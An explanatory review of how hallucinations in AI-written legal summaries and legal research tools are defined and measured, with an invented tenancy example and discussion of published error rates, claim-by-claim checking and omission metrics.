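# Hallucination in AI Summaries of Legal Text: How It Is Measured and Whether Readers' Trust Follows the Errors

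## What counts as a hallucination in a legal summary

A hallucination in an AI-written summary is content that the source document does not support. The word comes from research on large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word from enormous quantities of text. Lawyers, judges and officials now use these models to summarise judgments, pleadings, depositions, contracts and asylum interviews. This raises the questions of how often the summaries contain unsupported statements and whether readers trust those statements less than the supported ones. Few studies have looked at legal summaries directly. Much of the evidence comes from related applications, such as legal question answering and legal research tools, and most of it concerns models that newer ones had overtaken by December 2026.

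### The texts and their readers

Akter, Çano and colleagues (2025) reviewed 123 papers in *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* and found that court rulings were the largest group of texts studied. The rest included legislative bills, European Union acts, privacy policies and legal briefs. The intended readers also vary. Lawyers use the headnotes to Indian Supreme Court judgments, while a plain-English summary of a privacy policy is for a consumer who will probably never open the original.

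Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026) point out in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* that depositions have had less attention. A deposition is sworn testimony that a witness gives before trial. The transcript often runs to hundreds of pages, and litigators want a summary while they are still assessing the case. According to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Survey* (2025), summarising documents and legal research are among the leading uses of generative AI in law, at 74% each, though Thomson Reuters sells tools for both.

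Judges seem to use AI more sparingly. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges, of whom 112 replied. More than 60% of those who replied had used an AI tool in judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. While 15.5% used AI to review documents, fewer than 10% reported using it to summarise text or audio. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) lists summarising as a potentially useful task for AI, provided the summary is checked for accuracy. Judges must still read the underlying documents themselves.

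Loose paraphrase does more damage in law than in most fields, because the legal effect of a sentence often depends on a condition or on who is speaking. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, used this to build test claims from decisions of the New York State Court of Appeals. One edit changes "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of", and another credits the majority's ruling to a dissenting judge. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) used a model to misstate holdings, the rulings for which lawyers cite a case. The model was given strategies such as reversing a presumption or substituting a different legal test. It was also asked to change limiting language, which can make a holding broader or narrower.

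An accurate statement of a real rule can mislead if the rule applies to a different situation. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. A federal rule sets a 30-day deadline for ordinary civil appeals, but its next paragraph allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A litigant on day 40 who believed the deadline was 30 days would give up an appeal they could still file.

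### One judgment, four claims

An invented case makes the terms easier to pin down. Suppose the source is a short judgment with this content:

> A tenant paid a £1,200 deposit. She argued that the landlord had never protected it, and she sought three times the sum. The court found that the landlord had protected it 12 days late. It ordered a £1,200 penalty and sent the question of costs back to the lower court.

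A language model summarises it as follows:

1. The tenant paid a £1,200 deposit.
2. The court found that the landlord never protected it.
3. The court imposed the penalty under the Housing Act 2004.
4. The court ordered a £1,200 penalty.

A *claim* is the smallest statement in a summary that a reader can check on its own. Claims need to be small because a longer sentence can be only partly right. Farzi and colleagues show a summary in which a "life insurance policy" has a value of $10 million. The deposition does contain the $10 million figure, but nothing in the cited testimony ties it to life insurance. A checker who treats the sentence as one claim has to reject all of it, while a checker who splits it can keep the figure and reject only the label.

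A claim has *support* when the source establishes it. The usual test is *entailment*, which means that if everything in the source is true, the claim must be true. Claims 1 and 4 pass easily. A claim need not match the source's wording. For example, the source also entails that the tenant won less than she asked for, although no sentence in it states this directly. Demir and Canbaz use this test to label claims as Supported, Refuted or Not Found.

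Claim 2 is a *contradicted claim*. The summary presents as a finding the tenant's argument that the landlord never protected the deposit, but the court found that the landlord protected it 12 days late. English housing law treats late protection and no protection differently. A landlord must protect a deposit through an authorised scheme within 30 days of receiving it, as the housing charity Shelter explains in *Tenancy deposit protection*. If the landlord fails, section 214 of the *Housing Act 2004* requires the court to order a payment of between one and three times the deposit.

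The Court of Appeal once allowed landlords to defeat such a claim by complying at any time before the hearing, so the difference between "late" and "never" could decide a case. Parliament has since reversed that rule, but the difference can still affect the size of the penalty, because courts are likely to consider whether the landlord took steps to put things right, according to Shelter's *Claims against landlords for non-compliance with deposit protection rules*. A lawyer who read claims 2 and 4 together would wrongly believe there was a useful precedent in which a landlord who never protected the deposit paid only the legal minimum.

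Claim 3 fails for a different reason. The source does not name any statute, so it neither supports nor contradicts the claim. Claims 2 and 3 are both *unsupported claims*, because the term covers claims the source contradicts as well as claims it doesn't establish. Demir and Canbaz create some of their Not Found claims the same way as claim 3, by inserting a plausible procedural detail that is absent from the decision.

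Real legal claims do not always fit three labels. Taranukhin and Shwartz add others, including "partial support", for a source that supports only a narrower statement, and "out of scope", for authority that does not apply to the place, date or type of case. They also limit checking to *consequential* claims, those that could plausibly change what the user does, depending on whether they are true. That seems a sensible way to reduce the work for a long summary. It would not help in the deposit case, where even the routine first claim sets the range of the penalty.

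The summary leaves out the order on costs. This is an *omission*, which means that the summary lacks something from the source that a legal reader needs. Costs are the legal expenses that one side may have to pay the other, and in a dispute over £1,200 they could easily exceed the penalty. A client who read only the summary might think the case was over. Checking the summary's four claims would not reveal the gap, because a checker can find an omission only by starting from the source and looking for each important point in the summary. The checker must also judge which points are important. Lawyers could reasonably disagree, for example, about whether the summary should have included the tenant's request for three times the deposit.

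### Agreement with the source and agreement with the world

Claim 3 may well be true. If the tenancy was in England, section 214 is the obvious basis for a penalty of this kind, and a housing lawyer would probably name the Act without thinking. Whether the claim is a hallucination therefore depends on the standard used.

A summary is *faithful* if it agrees with its source document and *factual* if what it says is true. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage that wrongly describes water as having a smell. A summary of it that calls water odourless is factual but unfaithful. *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "factual hallucination" for content that is correct but has no basis in the source, such as a statement added to a news summary that Belfast is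 a city in the United Kingdom. Claim 3 is a legal example of the same kind of addition.

The two standards give different counts for the same four sentences, assuming that the court got its facts right and that it did act under the 2004 Act:

| Claim | Judged against the source | Judged against the world |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deposit of £1,200 | Supported | True |
| 2. Landlord never protected it | Contradicted | False |
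| 3. Penalty under the Housing Act 2004 | Unsupported | True |
| 4. Penalty of £1,200 | Supported | True |
| Errors | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Changing the standard lowers the claim-level rate, the share of claims that are faulty, from 50% to 25%. The output-level rate, the share of summaries with at least one faulty claim, stays the same because claim 2 is faulty under both standards. Neither rate counts the omission of the order on costs.

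Published results shift in the same way. Bao and colleagues had people annotate summaries by ten models and separated "benign" additions, which world knowledge or common sense supports, from "unwanted" ones. When only unwanted content counted, 49% of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, contained a hallucination. When benign and doubtful cases also counted, the figure was 84%, and the model dropped from fourth place to joint seventh. These were summaries of short, non-legal passages on which automatic detectors had disagreed, so the percentages don't show how often the model hallucinates in ordinary use. The change in ranking is more informative, because the summaries were the same under both counts.

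Legal sources use both standards, and sometimes a mixture. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary defines hallucinations as "incorrect or misleading results". This definition is based on truth, so claim 3 would probably not count as a hallucination. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) studies legal research tools, whose users want to know what the law is. It counts a response as hallucinated if it is incorrect or "misgrounded", meaning that it cites a source that does not support it. By that rule, claim 3 would be merely incomplete without a citation. If it cited the judgment, it would be a hallucination despite being true, because the judgment does not support it. A footnote adds that for document summarisation it would be more important to measure hallucination against the tool's input than against the facts of the world.

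There are good reasons to follow that advice. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) sets out a general scheme in which an evaluator first specifies what counts as true, which parts of that the model could see, and which authority prevails in a conflict. In its summarisation example, the source document prevails and outside knowledge can't override it. This is practical for legal work because the text of a judgment stays fixed while the law around it changes. Parliament has amended section 214 several times, so a label based on whether claim 3 is true would need a date. A lawyer who quotes a judgment also has to know what is in it. Anyone who relied on claim 3 to say that this court applied the Housing Act would misstate the judgment, even if the claim describes the Act correctly.

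A summary can meet the source-only standard and still repeat a false claim, especially when the source is a document that argues a case. Qi and colleagues assume that the news articles they work with are correct, so in their data a faithful summary cannot be false. Nobody can assume that of a pleading or a deposition. The tenant's pleading might falsely allege that the landlord never protected the deposit, and a summary could report that allegation faithfully. Such a summary stays accurate only if it attributes the claim to her. "The tenant alleges that the landlord never protected the deposit" is faithful to her pleading, but dropping the first four words produces a claim that the pleading cannot establish.

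### When the model fetches its own source

Many legal tools use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a search step picks out passages that seem relevant to the user's request from a collection, rather than from a single document the user has chosen, and a language model writes its answer from those passages. In *Judging AI* (2025), a US federal judge describes using a RAG tool after a Texas voting-rights trial with more than 5,000 pages of transcripts. The judge asked it to summarise the process for curbside voting, and within seconds it produced an account with page and line references to the testimony. The search may miss a passage or return one from the wrong jurisdiction, and the model may misstate a correctly retrieved passage. A summary can therefore be faithful to everything the model received and still leave out something important in the record.

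### What it would mean for trust to follow errors

Trust follows errors when readers rely less on the faulty statements in a summary than on the sound ones. In the deposit case, these readers would accept claims 1 and 4 and go back to the judgment before using claims 2 and 3. General wariness of AI doesn't produce this pattern, because someone who doubts all four claims equally will spend as long confirming the £1,200 as checking the word "never". If time runs out, the false claim is as likely to go unchecked as any other. Researchers can look for the pattern in what readers accept, what they check or how confident they say they are.

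The choice of standard also affects what counts as a reader's error. A housing lawyer who accepts claim 3 from her own knowledge is right about the law, but an experiment that scores answers against the source would record an error. Omissions are even harder for readers to catch, because the summary contains no sentence to distrust. Only someone who already expected a ruling on costs would look for the missing order.

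## The errors found in legal summaries and legal AI tools, and how often they occur

Many published examples of hallucination in legal text come from research tools, which answer a lawyer's question by summarising the cases they retrieve. In spring 2024 Magesh and colleagues tested three of these tools: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. They set each published error beside what the case actually held. The products may have changed in the more than two years since then, so the examples show which errors can happen, but not how the tools perform in December 2026.

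### Kinds of error

The best-known kind of error is invented law. One Westlaw answer described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist, and the statement about deadlines that relied on it was probably wrong too. A tool can also cite a real case for a false claim. When researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned a real case with a working reference, but someone else had written the opinion.

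In a summary of one document, a reader can catch an invented authority by searching the document for the authority's name. This search helps less when the summary cites the right statute and article but the wrong paragraph. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents working on Chinese law, treats this as a separate type of error. In these agents, a language model plans its own steps and calls tools, such as a statute search.

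Legal summaries and AI tools also get dates and sums wrong. Zhou and colleagues give the examples of a limitation period stated as two years when Chinese law allows three, and a 2018 case that a model reads as 2008. A summary can also attach a real figure to the wrong thing, as when the deposition summary described earlier gave $10 million as the value of a "life insurance policy". A reader who only checked that the figure appeared in the transcript would miss the error.

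Several of the Westlaw errors attributed a ruling to the wrong court. One answer credited the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, with a decision by a small panel of its judges, even though a larger group of its judges had reheard the case and overruled the panel. In another answer, the Nebraska Supreme Court reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which a US lawyer would immediately recognize as impossible. The Ninth Circuit error is much harder to spot because the panel did rule that way.

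A related mistake is to report a party's argument as the court's finding, as the tenancy summary did with "never protected". In *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock*, the court rejected the defendant's argument that a federal statute was unconstitutional, but Westlaw's answer was that the court had recognised the statute as unconstitutional. In a dispute over the online game Second Life, the answer credited the court with recognising players' intellectual property rights, when the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game. Both answers drew on material in the judgment but attributed it to the wrong speaker, so a keyword search would seem to confirm them.

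Four of the ten Westlaw errors that Magesh and colleagues published state the opposite of what the court held. One described a US broadcasting policy on "fleeting expletives" as arbitrary and capricious, when the Supreme Court had found that it was not. Two others gave the trial court's view as the result, even though a higher court had reversed it. In *Doo v. Packwood*, the appeal court reversed a finding that a ban on running a grocery store in a building was unenforceable, and in *Chizmar v. Mackie*, the Supreme Court of Alaska reversed a trial court that had refused damages for emotional harm. An appeal judgment has to describe the lower court's decision before overturning it, so the rejected ruling appears in the text. A model could make this error by picking up that passage and missing the reversal, but nobody outside the companies could inspect the products to confirm it.

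Omitting a condition can be just as serious and changes fewer words. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a rule that a loan contract "between natural persons" is formed when the lender provides the loan. Without those three words, the rest of the quotation is still accurate, but the rule seems to cover banks and companies too. A claim-by-claim check should catch this, because the shortened statement is broader than the source, but it would miss an exception that the source states in a separate sentence and the summary omits. Zhou and colleagues count a missing exception only when it would decide the outcome, which seems right, since no summary can include every exception.

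Omissions in general are harder to document, but Lexis+ AI produced a clear one. It described a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, but left out that the Missouri Supreme Court had struck the law down in that case. Magesh and colleagues counted the answer as a hallucination, although its account of what the law had provided came from the judgment. An answer or summary can also wrongly state that something is absent. A Westlaw answer stated that one case did not mention another, although the court had expressly relied on it. Searching for the case name would expose that error, but a lawyer might have to read a whole transcript to check a deposition summary's statement that a witness never discussed a meeting.

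Finally, a model may add a legal conclusion that is not in the source. Hou, Jurayj and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps or Hallucinations?*, gave models the earlier part of a US case document, with passages from the cases it went on to cite, and asked for the next paragraph. In a bankruptcy case, the original paragraph was a string of references. The model's version discussed the authorities and concluded that a Mr Bonilla had to repay $3,000 with 6% interest. Hou and colleagues treated this as an acceptable alternative to the original, which is reasonable when the task is to draft legal analysis. But if a summary included that conclusion when the document had not decided the point, it would be reporting a ruling that no court had made.

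### Errors outside the list

The taxonomy in *LexAgentHallu* includes errors that these categories miss. Zhou and colleagues developed its 27 kinds of error with legal practitioners. Nineteen concern the law or the facts, and the other eight are errors in how an agent works, such as picking the wrong search tool or forgetting the user's request.

Most of the nineteen categories match errors described above, but a few are new. A model can get the parties and the result roughly right and still use the wrong legal category. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a "void" contract being called "voidable", which matters because a voidable contract stands until someone sets it aside. They also distinguish dismissing an action for a procedural defect from dismissing the claim on its merits. A claimant whose action fails on procedure may be able to start again, so a summary that used the wrong phrase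 could make the claim seem to be over when it wasn't. Another category is self-contradiction, such as calling a contract valid in one place and voidable in another. A careful reader can find this error without opening the source, which is rare among the errors described here.

The taxonomy has no separate category for reporting a litigant's argument as a finding, though "party confusion" comes close. It also does not count an added legal opinion as an error, because the agents it covers are meant to solve legal problems and their users want an opinion. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that common-law systems may produce errors outside the taxonomy, such as confusing binding with persuasive precedent.

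Hou and colleagues call every difference between a model's text and a human's a "gap", and ask which gaps are not errors. When a judge cites three cases in a row for one point and the model gives each case its own sentence, they see a harmless difference in organisation. They count a citation to a case that does not exist, or a statement that the cited case does not support, as a hallucination.

Hou and colleagues' scheme looks too lenient for summaries in one respect. If the original explains that case A reversed case B, and the model discusses both without mentioning the reversal, they class this as a mismatch that may still be acceptable. A lawyer relying on such a summary could cite case B without knowing it had been reversed. The scheme is also stricter than a summary reader needs, because it generally treats repetition, informal style and badly formatted citations as hallucinations,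 although none of these makes a statement unsupported.

Research tools also sometimes present outdated law as current. Lexis+ AI presented *Arturo D.*, a California decision on vehicle searches, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, even though *Lopez* had overturned it. A summary of *Arturo D.* alone could report its holding completely faithfully, but a reader might wrongly assume that the holding was still the law.

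### Questions about cases from memory

In *Large Legal Fictions*, the largest count of legal hallucinations, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) put more than 800,000 queries to four models that were current in 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. They drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the US federal courts and asked 14 kinds of question about them, giving the models case names and citations but not the judgments. Some questions were simple, such as which judge wrote the opinion, and others were about the central holding or the factual background.

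For nine kinds of question with answers in existing databases, the hallucination rate was the share of responses that differed from the correct answer. Refusals to answer did not count as hallucinations. The rate ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. One question asked whether two cases agreed or disagreed. The models did little better on it than random guessing, which would be right about half the time, and sometimes did worse.

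The other five kinds of question had no answer key, so Dahl and colleagues looked for contradictions. They asked a model the same question twice, at a setting that lets its answers vary, and used GPT-4 to judge whether the two answers conflicted. If they did, at least one had to be false. A model that repeated the same mistake would pass, so the method gives only a minimum error rate, which was 59% for questions about the core legal issue and 63% for questions about the central holding. The method was also known to miss GPT-4's tendency to state that a case had ended with the Supreme Court's decision, when the Court sends many cases back to lower courts for more proceedings.

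All four models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on those from district courts, where most litigation begins. Among Supreme Court cases, the error rates of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 dropped sharply for roughly the most prominent tenth. This pattern suggests that the models were relying on memory, since they had probably seen far more text about famous cases during training. A model summarising a judgment has the text in front of it, so its accuracy should depend much less on how famous the case is.

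Dahl and colleagues deliberately excluded errors measured against a supplied text, although they name summarising judicial opinions as a task where such errors would be especially harmful. Their 58% figure therefore does not estimate the error rate in summaries. It is relevant to one type of unsupported claim, in which a model fills a gap in the source with law from its training data. In the tenancy example, the model added the Housing Act 2004 and happened to be right. These results give little reason to expect a 2023 model to be right about an obscure case.

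They also tested questions with a false premise, such as asking about a dissent that the named judge never wrote. Llama 2, which performed worst on the other questions, did very well on these. It often did so by falsely denying that the case or the judge existed, which the scoring counted as a successful rejection of the premise. In those cases, a user who asked for a summary of the dissent would not have received an invented one, but would have been misinformed about the case or the judge.

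Dahl and colleagues also compared the models' confidence with their accuracy and found that all four were overconfident. GPT-4 was right most often, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 19 percentage points, compared with about 10 for GPT-3.5 and 6 for PaLM 2. GPT-4's confidence was therefore a worse guide than PaLM 2's to which answers needed checking.

### Commercial research tools

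Magesh and colleagues tested whether retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) had solved the problem of hallucination, as some vendors suggested. They publicly registered 202 queries before the evaluation, which kept them from choosing questions that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, 70 depended on a particular place or time, 30 concerned simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise.

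Legally trained graders classified every response as accurate, hallucinated or incomplete. Accurate responses were correct and cited sources that supported them. Hallucinated responses were incorrect or misgrounded, as defined earlier. Incomplete responses were refusals or correct answers without citations.

| Tool (2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
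| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | just over 1 in 6 | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | about 1 in 3 | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | just over 1 in 6 | 175 words |

GPT-4, which worked without any documents, hallucinated more often than all three tools. Retrieval evidently helped, but the tools still made far more errors than the "nearly zero" a Thomson Reuters executive had described in an interview.

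Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated at similar rates, but Lexis+ AI was accurate far more often. It gave nearly four accurate responses for each hallucinated one, while Ask Practical Law AI gave about one. Ask Practical Law AI searched only a library of practice articles by in-house lawyers, so it often could not give a useful answer. When Magesh and colleagues looked only at direct answers, those from Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

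Westlaw's rate needs a different adjustment, for length, because its answers were the longest and a single false statement was enough to count a whole response as hallucinated. If a share *p* of claims is wrong and errors fall independently, the chance that an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 2% of claims wrong, the chance is 18% for an answer with ten claims and 33% for one with twenty. The same formula implies that answers as long as Westlaw's would contain an error about 26% of the time if they had Lexis+ AI's error rate per word. By this rough estimate, length accounts for a little over half the difference between the two products, and Westlaw still had a higher error rate per word.

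The study's example of a misgrounded answer correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases. A reader can discover that a case is invented by looking it up, but has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the claim.

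LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues accept that this was true in the narrow sense that the links led to real legal documents. They point out that a tool could meet that standard by answering every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case.

### Longer legal writing and agents

Tests of longer legal work have produced much higher figures. Hou and colleagues estimated that around 80% of the paragraphs written by GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, both released in 2024, contained a hallucination. The estimate came from an automatic detector. They labelled 40 paragraphs with the help of legal experts, used 20 as examples for the detector, and tested it on the other 20. The best detector had an F1 score of 67%, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the true labels it found. The choice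 of model for the detector also mattered, because one tended to report too many problems and two others too few. Because the test set had only 20 paragraphs and the count included repetition and poor formatting, the 80% is best taken as a sign that problems were common.

The most recent figures come from Zhou and colleagues, who tested 18 combinations of models and agent designs on Chinese legal problems. The models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer releases had replaced by December 2026. The share of runs with at least one error ranged from 89% for the best combination, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, to almost 99% for the worst, built on a much smaller model.

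Zhou and colleagues made these problems hard on purpose. They gave each closed-ended question to six models, four times each, and kept it only if all 24 attempts failed. They also examined all of the agent's work, including its reasoning and tool use, and counted errors that never reached the final answer. Even when an agent answered an objective question correctly, its work contained a legal or factual error 68% of the time on average. A lawyer who checked only the conclusion would have missed the error, although in many cases the conclusion would still have been good enough to use.

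An LLM judge scored the runs using a checklist for each question, which legal experts had verified. It agreed with human experts on about 87% of the decisions they reviewed. The 89% headline rate counts every run with at least one recorded error, so even a low rate of false alarms could inflate it. For example, if the judge made 20 independent checks on each faultless run, with a 2% chance of a false alarm on each check, it would wrongly record an error in about a third of those runs. The agreement rate does not separate false alarms from missed errors, so it can't show how much of the 89% comes from the judge's mistakes.

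Some types of error tended to occur together. Mistakes about deadlines appeared with mistakes about the route of appeal 2.8 times as often as expected by chance, and confusion over the rank of a legal source appeared with confusion over competing legal doctrines seven times as often as expected by chance. Nobody has shown that the same is true of summaries, but if it is, a reader who finds a wrong deadline would have good reason to check the appeal route next.

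### Summaries of judgments

Studies of legal summaries have mostly measured overall quality, which makes it hard to extract an error rate. Older systems were often extractive, meaning they copied whole sentences from the judgment. Extractive systems could not invent sentences, though a poor selection could still mislead. Language models write new sentences, and the usual scoring methods are poorly suited to checking whether those sentences are true.

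The standard automatic score, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. In the tenancy example, a summary with "never protected" instead of "protected 12 days late" would score almost as well. For *Legal Case Document Summarization* (2022), a senior law academic and two recent graduates rated summaries of five Indian cases produced by seven methods. Methods trained on example summaries had earned better ROUGE scores than untrained ones, but the experts' ratings did not show the same advantage. Although five cases are too few to settle which method was best, the result casts doubt on rankings based on shared words.

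In *CaseSumm*, Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues (2025) gathered about 25,600 US Supreme Court opinions and their syllabuses, the official summaries that accompany them. They also compared automatic scores of generated summaries with human evaluations. Scores from language models tracked the human evaluations no better than traditional measures did. The generated summaries contained hallucinations, including wrong citations of precedent and misrepresented case facts, two errors also found in legal research tools.

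*CJEUSumm*, by Rataj, Steffes and colleagues, pairs 26,218 decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union with the court's own press releases, in up to 23 languages. They tested newer models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and a smaller version of each) on texts in English, German and Polish, and found comparatively strong performance. A press release or a syllabus is useful for identifying omissions because it gives an independent view of what mattered in the case. It cannot settle every dispute about omissions, because a press officer writing for the public might leave out an order on costs that the losing party urgently needs to know about.

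### Why the percentages do not form a ranking

It is tempting to put the published rates side by side:

| Study | Task | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl and colleagues | Questions about US cases, from memory | A wrong answer, by comparison with a database | 58–88% of questions |
| Magesh and colleagues | US legal research with retrieved documents | Any false statement or unsupportive source | 17–33% of queries |
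| Hou and colleagues | Writing the next paragraph of a US case document | Bad citations, but also repetition, style and format | About 80% of paragraphs |
| Zhou and colleagues | Hard problems in Chinese law | Any of 27 kinds of error, in the working or the answer | 89–99% of runs |

These figures can't be used to rank the models because the tasks differed too much. Llama 2, from 2023, had to get one fact right per question. The agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, had to complete a long piece of legal work without a single error, on a problem selected for its difficulty. Ranking the two by these figures would put the Gemini agent just behind Llama 2, which anyone who has used both would find implausible.

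The two studies also treat refusals differently. A model that refused every question would have had a hallucination rate of 0% in the study by Dahl and colleagues. Magesh and colleagues would also have recorded no hallucinations, but they would have reported the model as 100% incomplete. A summariser can similarly lower its hallucination rate by keeping to a few safe sentences and leaving out everything difficult, but this makes the summary less useful.

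All the figures in the table are output-level rates, or close to it, and the outputs range from a single name to an agent's complete working. Converting them into claim-level rates would require knowing how many claims each output contains and how the errors are distributed among the outputs. For example, ten errors in ten summaries produce an output-level rate of 100% if each summary contains one error, but 10% if one summary contains all ten, even though the claim-level rate is the same in both cases.

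Comparisons within a single study are safer. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw were given the same queries and judged by the same definitions, so the difference between their rates is informative once answer length is taken into account. A lawyer choosing a tool to summarise depositions would still need a test on depositions, with errors weighted by how much harm they could do. None of the four rates weights errors by harm. *LexAgentHallu*, for example, counts one faulty run whether an agent cites the wrong paragraph of an article or invents the article.

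## Checking a summary claim by claim

To calculate a claim-level rate, a checker has to split the summary into claims, find the source passages that bear on each claim, label each claim by comparing it with those passages, and combine the labels into a score. People can do all of this by hand, but recent studies mostly use language models for at least part of it. The checker's choices can change the score even when the summary stays the same.

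### The four steps

Splitting a sentence can leave a piece that is unclear on its own. *CREDENCE* (2026), which describes an automatic splitter, illustrates this with a sentence that dates Albert Einstein's theory of special relativity and then his Nobel Prize. Splitting it at "and" produces "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is. The splitter detects the pronoun and replaces it with the name. In a judgment with two appellants and three judges, a splitter that chose the wrong name would turn a true claim into a false one.

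Splitting a sentence into claims can also break the link between two facts. If "the court reduced the penalty because the landlord acted quickly" becomes "the court reduced the penalty" and "the landlord acted quickly", both claims could be true even if the court reduced the penalty for a different reason. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) tries to prevent this by having the model restore missing context and identify relationships within the sentence before splitting it.

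Some methods for splitting a text into claims let the evaluator choose how much of the text the claims cover. The prompt in *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a benchmark on Canadian case law, includes a sample sentence describing Charles Babbage as "a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic". At the low-coverage setting, the sample output is a single claim that Babbage was a mathematician and philosopher. Babbage was English and was not a food critic, so this setting omits both errors before the claims are checked.

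The claim-level rate also depends on how finely the summary is split into claims. The deposit summary has four claims, two of them unsupported. A stricter checker might split "The tenant paid a £1,200 deposit" into one claim about the payment and another about the amount, and do the same with the penalty. That makes six claims with the same two errors, so the claim-level rate falls from 50% to 33%. The output-level rate stays the same, which is one reason to report both.

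The next step is to find the relevant passages. In the deposit case a checker can read the whole judgment, but a long transcript has to be searched, and if the search misses the right passage, a supported claim looks unsupported. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) tested how the evidence supplied affects the results of splitting claims into parts, using general fact-checking datasets. On one dataset, splitting raised the F1 score by about 6 points when each part came with its own evidence. When every part came with the same evidence as the original claim, splitting barely raised the score on that dataset and lowered it by almost 7 points on another.

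A person or an LLM judge then labels each claim. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a usable test, which counts a claim as faithful if a generic reader would agree that it is true "according to the given doc" and puts all other claims in a single category. For legal summaries, it seems better to separate claims that the source contradicts from claims that it neither supports nor contradicts, because a lawyer has to correct the first kind but may be able to keep the second after checking it elsewhere.

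The judgment does not support two of the four claims in the deposit summary, but it contradicts only one of those two, claim 2. The contradiction rate is therefore 25%, and the claim-level rate is 50%.

There are two ways to calculate the claim-level rate across several summaries. Suppose one summary has two claims, one of them unsupported, and another has 18 claims, all supported. Pooling the claims gives 1 unsupported claim in 20, or 5%. Averaging the two summaries' rates, 50% and 0%, gives 25%. Pooling suits a reader who wants to know what share of all claims are unsupported, while averaging gives a short summary as much weight as a long one. Papers do not always state which method they use.

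### How the method developed

Three systems from 2022 to 2024 supplied most of the components of claim-by-claim checking. Existing entailment models had been trained mainly on pairs of sentences and did poorly when given a whole document and a whole summary. *SummaC*, by Laban and colleagues (2022), instead compared every sentence of the summary with every sentence of the source. Its simplest version kept the best score for each summary sentence and averaged those scores. This works well when one source sentence is enough to support a summary sentence.

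*FActScore*, by Min and colleagues (2023), split the sentences of long texts, such as biographies, into "atomic facts" and calculated the share that a reference like Wikipedia supported. It therefore tested factuality, but the same calculation works with a court judgment as the reference. The score measures only whether the stated facts are right, so a biography that gave only a correct date of birth could get a perfect score.

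*RefChecker*, by Hu and colleagues (2024), turned each claim into a triple of subject, predicate and object, such as (landlord, never protected, deposit). It also separated claims that the reference contradicts from "neutral" claims, which the reference neither supports nor contradicts. Claims 2 and 3 in the deposit summary differ in this way.

### Checking for omissions

To find omissions, the checker works in reverse, listing the facts that a good summary needs and counting how many the summary contains. For the deposit judgment, a short list might have four: the size of the deposit, the finding of late protection, the size of the penalty, and the order sending costs back to the lower court. The summary contains the first and third, so its coverage is 50%. Coverage also depends on who writes the list. A lawyer who also wanted the tenant's allegation and the sum she asked for would list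 six facts, and coverage would drop to 33%.

*Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) used a checklist of 26 items that legal experts had designed for lawsuits, including the filing date, the parties, the remedies sought and any settlement. Twelve models summarised 100 US civil rights cases, 83 of them filed in 2025. The case files ranged from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. A language model extracted the checklist items from each generated summary and from an expert's summary of the same case, then compared the two. For an item with a single value, the generated summary earned full credit if its value matched the expert's and half credit if one value contained the other.

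Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, did best. It included 55.3% of the information in the experts' checklist (recall), and 66.6% of the information in its own checklist matched the experts' (precision). Ten of the 12 models had precision at least 10 percentage points above their recall, and Dou and colleagues conclude that omission is a bigger problem than hallucination.

That conclusion looks right, although the precision figure is not a hallucination rate. It is measured against the expert's summary, not the court documents, so a true detail that the expert left out lowers precision just as an invented one does. The third of Gemini's information that did not match therefore probably includes many accurate statements, which strengthens the case for omission.

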